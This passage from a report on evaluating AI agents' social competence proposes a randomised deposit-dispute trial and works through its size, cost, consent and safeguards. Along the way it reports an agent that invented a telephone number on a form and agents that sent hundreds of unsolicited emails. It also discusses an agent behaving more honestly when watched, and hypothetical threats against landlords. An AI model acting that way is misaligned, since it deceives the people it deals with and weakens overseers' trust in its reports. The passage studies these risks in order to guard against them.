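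Good tests of social cognition would still help explain failures. If an agent lost a dispute, evaluators might be able to tell from its scores whether it had misread the other side or bargained badly. But Burnell and colleagues write that tests of separate abilities can't replace tests of a system doing the whole task, and that nobody has yet established how each ability relates to real-world performance.

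### Design rules from known faults

Earlier tests have failed in ways that a better one could avoid.

| Known fault | Design rule |
|---|---|
| NICE tested communication with only 12 questions | Define a range of social life and sample tasks from it |
| Simulated patients did much better than real ones in the Oxford trial | Use real counterparts |
| No human manager ran a shop under the same conditions as Luna | Give human professionals the same cases, tools and budget |
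| Failing at a task may only show that a model lacks the technical knowledge | Score only cases where it has the knowledge |
| Clients in Project Deal didn't notice that they had a weaker agent | Check outcomes instead of impressions |
| Short conversations can't show whether anyone keeps a promise | Run for weeks |
| Luna dismissed an employee only after a human prompt | Record all human help |
| Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the vending simulation | Keep the tasks secret |

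Defining the range of tasks is probably the hardest part of designing a test. Researchers could ask a few thousand adults to spend a month noting down everything they needed another person or an institution to do, then draw tasks at random from the list. Most entries would be easy, such as booking a haircut, so the researchers would have to draw extra tasks from the rarer and harder ones.

The rule about knowledge is harder to apply to real cases. Wu and colleagues were able to have each model try every task alone first, but the facts of a real dispute are incomplete at the start, and dropping cases halfway through would spoil the comparison between groups. Researchers could instead give every candidate the files from 50 closed cases in advance and ask what each client was owed. Only candidates who got at least, say, 45 right would enter the trial.

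Real cases are easier to keep secret than written ones, because a dispute that hasn't started can't be in a model's training data. Researchers can keep some written tasks private. Wu and colleagues did this with 80 of their 240 tasks and found that models scored about the same on the public and private ones.

#### What counts as help?

An experiment with Apple's App Store shows why the record of human help has to be detailed. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent write a simple breathing-exercise app and get it published. The agent submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple accepted it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of its login details. Without these details, readers could underestimate the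 agent from the count of five or overestimate it from a headline that it had published an app by itself.

Kapoor and colleagues also read the agent's logs and found that the agent made up a telephone number when Apple's form required one. It had asked for help with the login, so this would have been hard to predict.

### A worked example: tenants' deposits

Disputes over rental deposits would make a good first test. They are common, they involve an opponent who may hide facts, and they end in a sum of money that researchers can check. The amounts are also small enough to limit the harm from a mistake.

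Suppose a housing charity invites tenants whose landlords have kept their deposits to join a trial. Researchers randomly assign each tenant to an AI agent or a trained human adviser. Both have email, a telephone, the same budget and 12 weeks. The agent also has a human partner to sign its letters.

Before the assignment, two housing lawyers read each tenant's account and documents and agree on a fair settlement figure. Neither the agent nor the adviser sees this figure. A case counts as a success if bank records show that the tenant received at least that much within 12 weeks and a check of the messages finds no serious lie. Setting the figure in advance allows for sensible compromises, which some earlier tests penalized. The lawyers will sometimes set the figure too high because a tenant hasn't mentioned damage, such as a burnt carpet. Random assignment should spread such cases about evenly,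 so the comparison would still be fair.

Some tenants on the charity's waiting list could form a third group and argue their own cases with the help of a leaflet. Their results would show roughly how well ordinary adults do, for comparison with the professional standard set by the advisers.

#### How many cases?

If about half the cases succeed, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

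Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size.

| Difference | Cases in each group |
|---|---|
| 20 points | About 100 |
| 10 points | About 390 |
| 5 points | About 1,570 |
| 2 points | About 9,800 |

For comparison, the Remote Labor Index has 240 projects. The best model's success rate of 41% therefore has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which is small enough to separate it from a model at 21% but not from one at 38%. Comparing models on identical projects can narrow the margin, but models can't be compared this way on a landlord's dispute, because it can be settled only once.

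Researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as passing. A small trial that finds no difference is weak evidence that the agent matches the advisers, because it would probably miss a real difference. Under a better rule, the agent passes if the 95% confidence interval for its success rate minus the advisers' rate lies wholly above −5 percentage points. If the two are equally good, the agent would have an 80% chance of passing with 1,570 cases in each group.

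The trial needs more cases if researchers want to see how landlords adapt. A company that owns hundreds of flats might learn after 20 disputes that the agent always settles in the final week. To observe this, researchers could assign each landlord to one group, so that the landlord always faces the same kind of adviser. Cases with the same landlord tend to end alike, so each adds less information. With five cases per landlord and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the trial needs 1.4 times as many cases (1 + 4 × 0.1), or about 2,200 in each group.

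#### Cost and speed

If a human adviser spends six hours on a case at $40 an hour, 1,570 cases cost about $377,000. Recruiting tenants and checking the results might add $100 a case, or another $314,000 for both groups.

The agent could be far more expensive if it keeps running while it waits for replies. The App Store experiment by Kapoor and colleagues cost about $1,000, of which about $975 went on checking whether Apple had replied. The agent cut its own running cost from $35 to $3 an hour, but even at $3, waiting for 12 weeks would cost about $6,000 a case, or $9.5 million for the whole group. Software that runs the agent only when a message arrives would avoid most of this cost.

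Shortening the trial is harder. If the charity finds 60 suitable tenants a week, recruiting 3,140 takes a year, and by then the model will be several generations old. Researchers who settled for detecting a 10-point difference could finish in about six months, including the 12 weeks needed for the last cases. They could also keep the human group running and add each new model when it is released, comparing it only with advisers who worked in the same months.

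None of this would show whether an agent could handle the builder's nine-month dispute. To study such cases, researchers could follow a few agents closely and read everything they write. Kapoor and colleagues recommend this method for finding out what an agent can do at its best, but warn that it can't rank models. Even five successes in five attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%.

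### Consent, disclosure and harm

Tenants can consent to the trial, but someone who urgently needs $900 may not feel free to refuse help. The charity should therefore offer a human adviser to anyone who declines, and let people in the AI group switch to one at any time. A switch would count as a failure for the agent.

The landlords' position is less clear. People don't ordinarily choose the other side's representative, so it may be acceptable for a landlord to face an AI adviser without agreeing to it. But researchers would also be studying the landlord's messages, so they should ask permission for that. If the landlord refused, they could still count the outcome, because the tenant can report the payment.

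#### Should the landlord know?

Telling landlords that they are dealing with an AI may change the result. Some might ignore an AI when they would have answered a human, and others might be more open with it. A fall in the success rate would then partly reflect landlords' attitudes to AI rather than the agent's ability.

Landlords who joined a mediation scheme beforehand could agree not to be told which kind of adviser they had until the end. That would separate the effect of the adviser's skill from the effect of knowing it is an AI, but landlords who join such schemes are probably more reasonable than those who don't. For the main trial, disclosure from the first message seems right. A landlord may reasonably want to know before making a concession or revealing something personal, and the EU's AI Act contains a duty to inform people when they are dealing with an AI system. Agents that work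 openly will face the same reactions to disclosure outside the trial, so any forecast of their usefulness should include the effect of those reactions.

Researchers must also decide what to tell the agent about the test. Kapoor and colleagues told theirs that it was being evaluated, arguing that success shows ability whether or not the agent knows about the test. That argument is weaker for tests of honesty, since an agent might lie less when it knows that people are checking. But if researchers hide the test, an agent that suspects one could treat real landlords as fictional. The safest course is to tell it truthfully that the people and the money are real and that researchers will read its messages.

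#### Protecting other people

An agent can harm people who never joined the trial. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents in AI Village, a project in which agents pursue open-ended goals, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. An agent working on deposits might threaten a landlord with a penalty that doesn't exist, or contact the landlord's employer. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that a second AI watch for such behaviour as it happens. A person should also be able to stop the agent at once, and researchers should correct any false statement the agent makes and repay any money gained from it.

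The trial should leave out evictions, cases with a history of violence, and anyone in a crisis. These exclusions make it safer but also easier, so a pass would be weak evidence of how an agent treats people in the most serious disputes. A lawyer should also watch the legal deadlines, so that a tenant doesn't lose their rights because an agent forgot one. Each time the lawyer had to step in, the trial would record the human help and count the case as failed.

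Publishing the messages would let others check the results, which Kapoor and colleagues consider essential. But the messages contain private information, and thousands of them together would show which kinds of pressure make people pay. Burnell and colleagues note that persuasion and deception can be harmful capabilities. Giving only approved researchers access to the messages would be a reasonable compromise.

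### Does a single score make sense?

A success rate for deposit disputes wouldn't measure general social competence, even though it would be easy to understand and convenient for tracking progress. An agent could do well after training only on these disputes. To test generality, researchers could add smaller trials in other areas, such as arranging care for an elderly parent or getting a permit for a street party. As in Ng's proposal, developers wouldn't know the areas in advance.

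Averaging the results would hide serious weaknesses. Suppose an agent ranks at the 90th percentile of people on five of the six parts of social competence and at the 5th on keeping commitments. Its average is about 76, but few clients would want an adviser who broke promises so often. A profile with a separate result for each part, as Burnell and colleagues suggest for mental abilities, would make the problem obvious.

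A profile still needs a pass mark, and a strict one can exclude most people. If the six parts were unrelated, only one person in 64 would score above the median on all of them. The parts are probably related, which would raise that share, but many capable adults would still fail. Requiring an agent to reach the 25th percentile on every part might be closer to what we ask of colleagues. We accept colleagues who negotiate poorly if they are honest and answer their messages.

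An article in *Science*, described in CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), argues that progress in AI shouldn't depend on whether a system can imitate, match or replace a person. For a tenant, it may be more useful to know whether an adviser with an agent recovers more money than an adviser alone. Adding another group to the trial could test this, but it wouldn't show whether the agent could manage without the adviser.
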